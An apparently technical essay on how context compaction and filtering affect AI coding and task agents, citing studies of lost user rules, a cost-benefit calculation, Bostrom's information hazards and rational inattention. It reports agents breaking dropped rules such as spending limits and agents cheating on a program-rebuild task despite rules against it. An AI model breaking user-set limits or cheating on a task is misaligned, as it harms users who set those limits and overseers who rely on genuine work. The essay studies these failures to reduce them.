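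The agents broke rules when summaries left them out, not simply because they got worse at following rules in long contexts. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without it, and never when Chen restored the rule. The same model broke rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries written by a DeepSeek model. Most of the losses involved a company's own rules, such as a spending limit. Models usually refused to disclose personal data or disable security logs even without a reminder.

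Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% is probably too high for ordinary use. Salle and colleagues provide more realistic figures from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. They dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Wang and colleagues in which only about 17% of user constraints survived, but that test mostly used open models with smaller context windows.

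Summaries also lose more rules over time. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the prompt for the summary included a request for constraints. The lost rules did not start the cheating in these runs, because the agents began cheating before the first compaction.

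A filter can meet the recall condition and still pose this danger, because accuracy gives every question equal weight. Suppose a filter raises the share of finished tasks by five percentage points. Suppose also that a rule matters in one task in a hundred, the filter drops it 30% of the time, and the agent then breaks it 40% of the time. Over 10,000 tasks, the filter leads to 500 more finished tasks and 12 more violations. It is worthwhile only if the harm from one violation is less than the benefit of about 42 finished tasks. That might be true of a misdirected email, but it would not be true of a deleted customer database.

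The obvious solution is to exempt rules from the filter. When Chen's software restored the rules after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. *Beyond Compaction* goes further and keeps everything the user wrote. Both methods use few tokens compared with the tool output that the filter can still delete.

They work less well for warnings that nobody has marked as rules. An error message showing that a test command deletes the user's files is tool output, and it may look like a leftover from a failed attempt. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes keeping a failed attempt until it no longer validly constrains later work. That is the right standard, but a filter can still misapply it because it has to predict what will matter later. When a mistake could do serious harm, it makes sense to keep text that might matter, even if doing so slightly lowers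 average accuracy.

### Information hazards and rational inattention

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists many ways in which true information can cause harm. Several of the entries fit irrelevant context, though in different ways:

| Hazard | Bostrom's description or example | Closest case in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | An advertising jingle draws a person's thoughts away from what they want to think about | The model works on an irrelevant puzzle in the prompt |
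| Bias | People who see a high number on a wheel of fortune give higher estimates of the number of African countries | The model uses a stray number in its calculation |
| Buried information | Lawyers hide a damaging document among masses of archive material | The model or search program fails to find the evidence |

The entry on buried information is about the effort that agents with limited computing resources spend on searching. In a footnote, Bostrom cites work from 1988 on how too much knowledge can make some AI systems perform worse. The entry doesn't cover cases in which a model finds the evidence and still answers incorrectly, which are closer to distraction or bias. Bostrom considers only true information, so his definition excludes outdated or false text in an agent's history. The paper doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are. It therefore supports the claim that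 irrelevant information can do harm, but not that filtering is worthwhile.

Economists have a theory of why people leave available information unused. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims developed in the early 2000s, processing information is costly, so a sensible person attends only to what is worth the effort. In a common version, the person maximizes

$$E[U] - \lambda I$$

where $E[U]$ is the expected value of the decision, $I$ is the amount of information the person takes in about the state of the world, and $\lambda$ is the cost of each unit.

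This theory explains why an agent might filter text to save money. It doesn't explain why filtering might make the agent's answers more accurate, because it assumes that people make the best possible use of whatever they take in. It also assumes that people can choose what to attend to, and so would ignore irrelevant text. A language model has to process all the text in its context, and the bill depends on the number of tokens, useful or not, so a filter has to remove the text that a person would ignore.

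### Having access and taking in

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often argue that a capable agent will seek knowledge whatever its goal, because knowledge is almost always useful. Good's theorem gives this idea some formal support. The idea is compatible with the claim that agents can gain by taking in less, because an agent can have access to information without putting it in its context.

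An agent can have access to a file without reading it. An unread file gets no attention weight, so it can't distract the model, and it stays available in case a later step needs it. An agent with good access can also use a stricter filter, because it can recover more of what the filter removes. A capable agent can therefore benefit from complete logs, large archives and powerful search tools, even if it reads only a small part of what they contain.

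With this separation, something still has to decide which parts the model reads. Search programs and sub-agents can do this, but both can pick the wrong text.

Giving an agent access to tools and files also takes up context, because the context has to list what it can open. In the invoice task, the tool descriptions alone took up 12,000 tokens. A short index would take up less space, but the agent would have to choose a tool or file based on only a few words about each.
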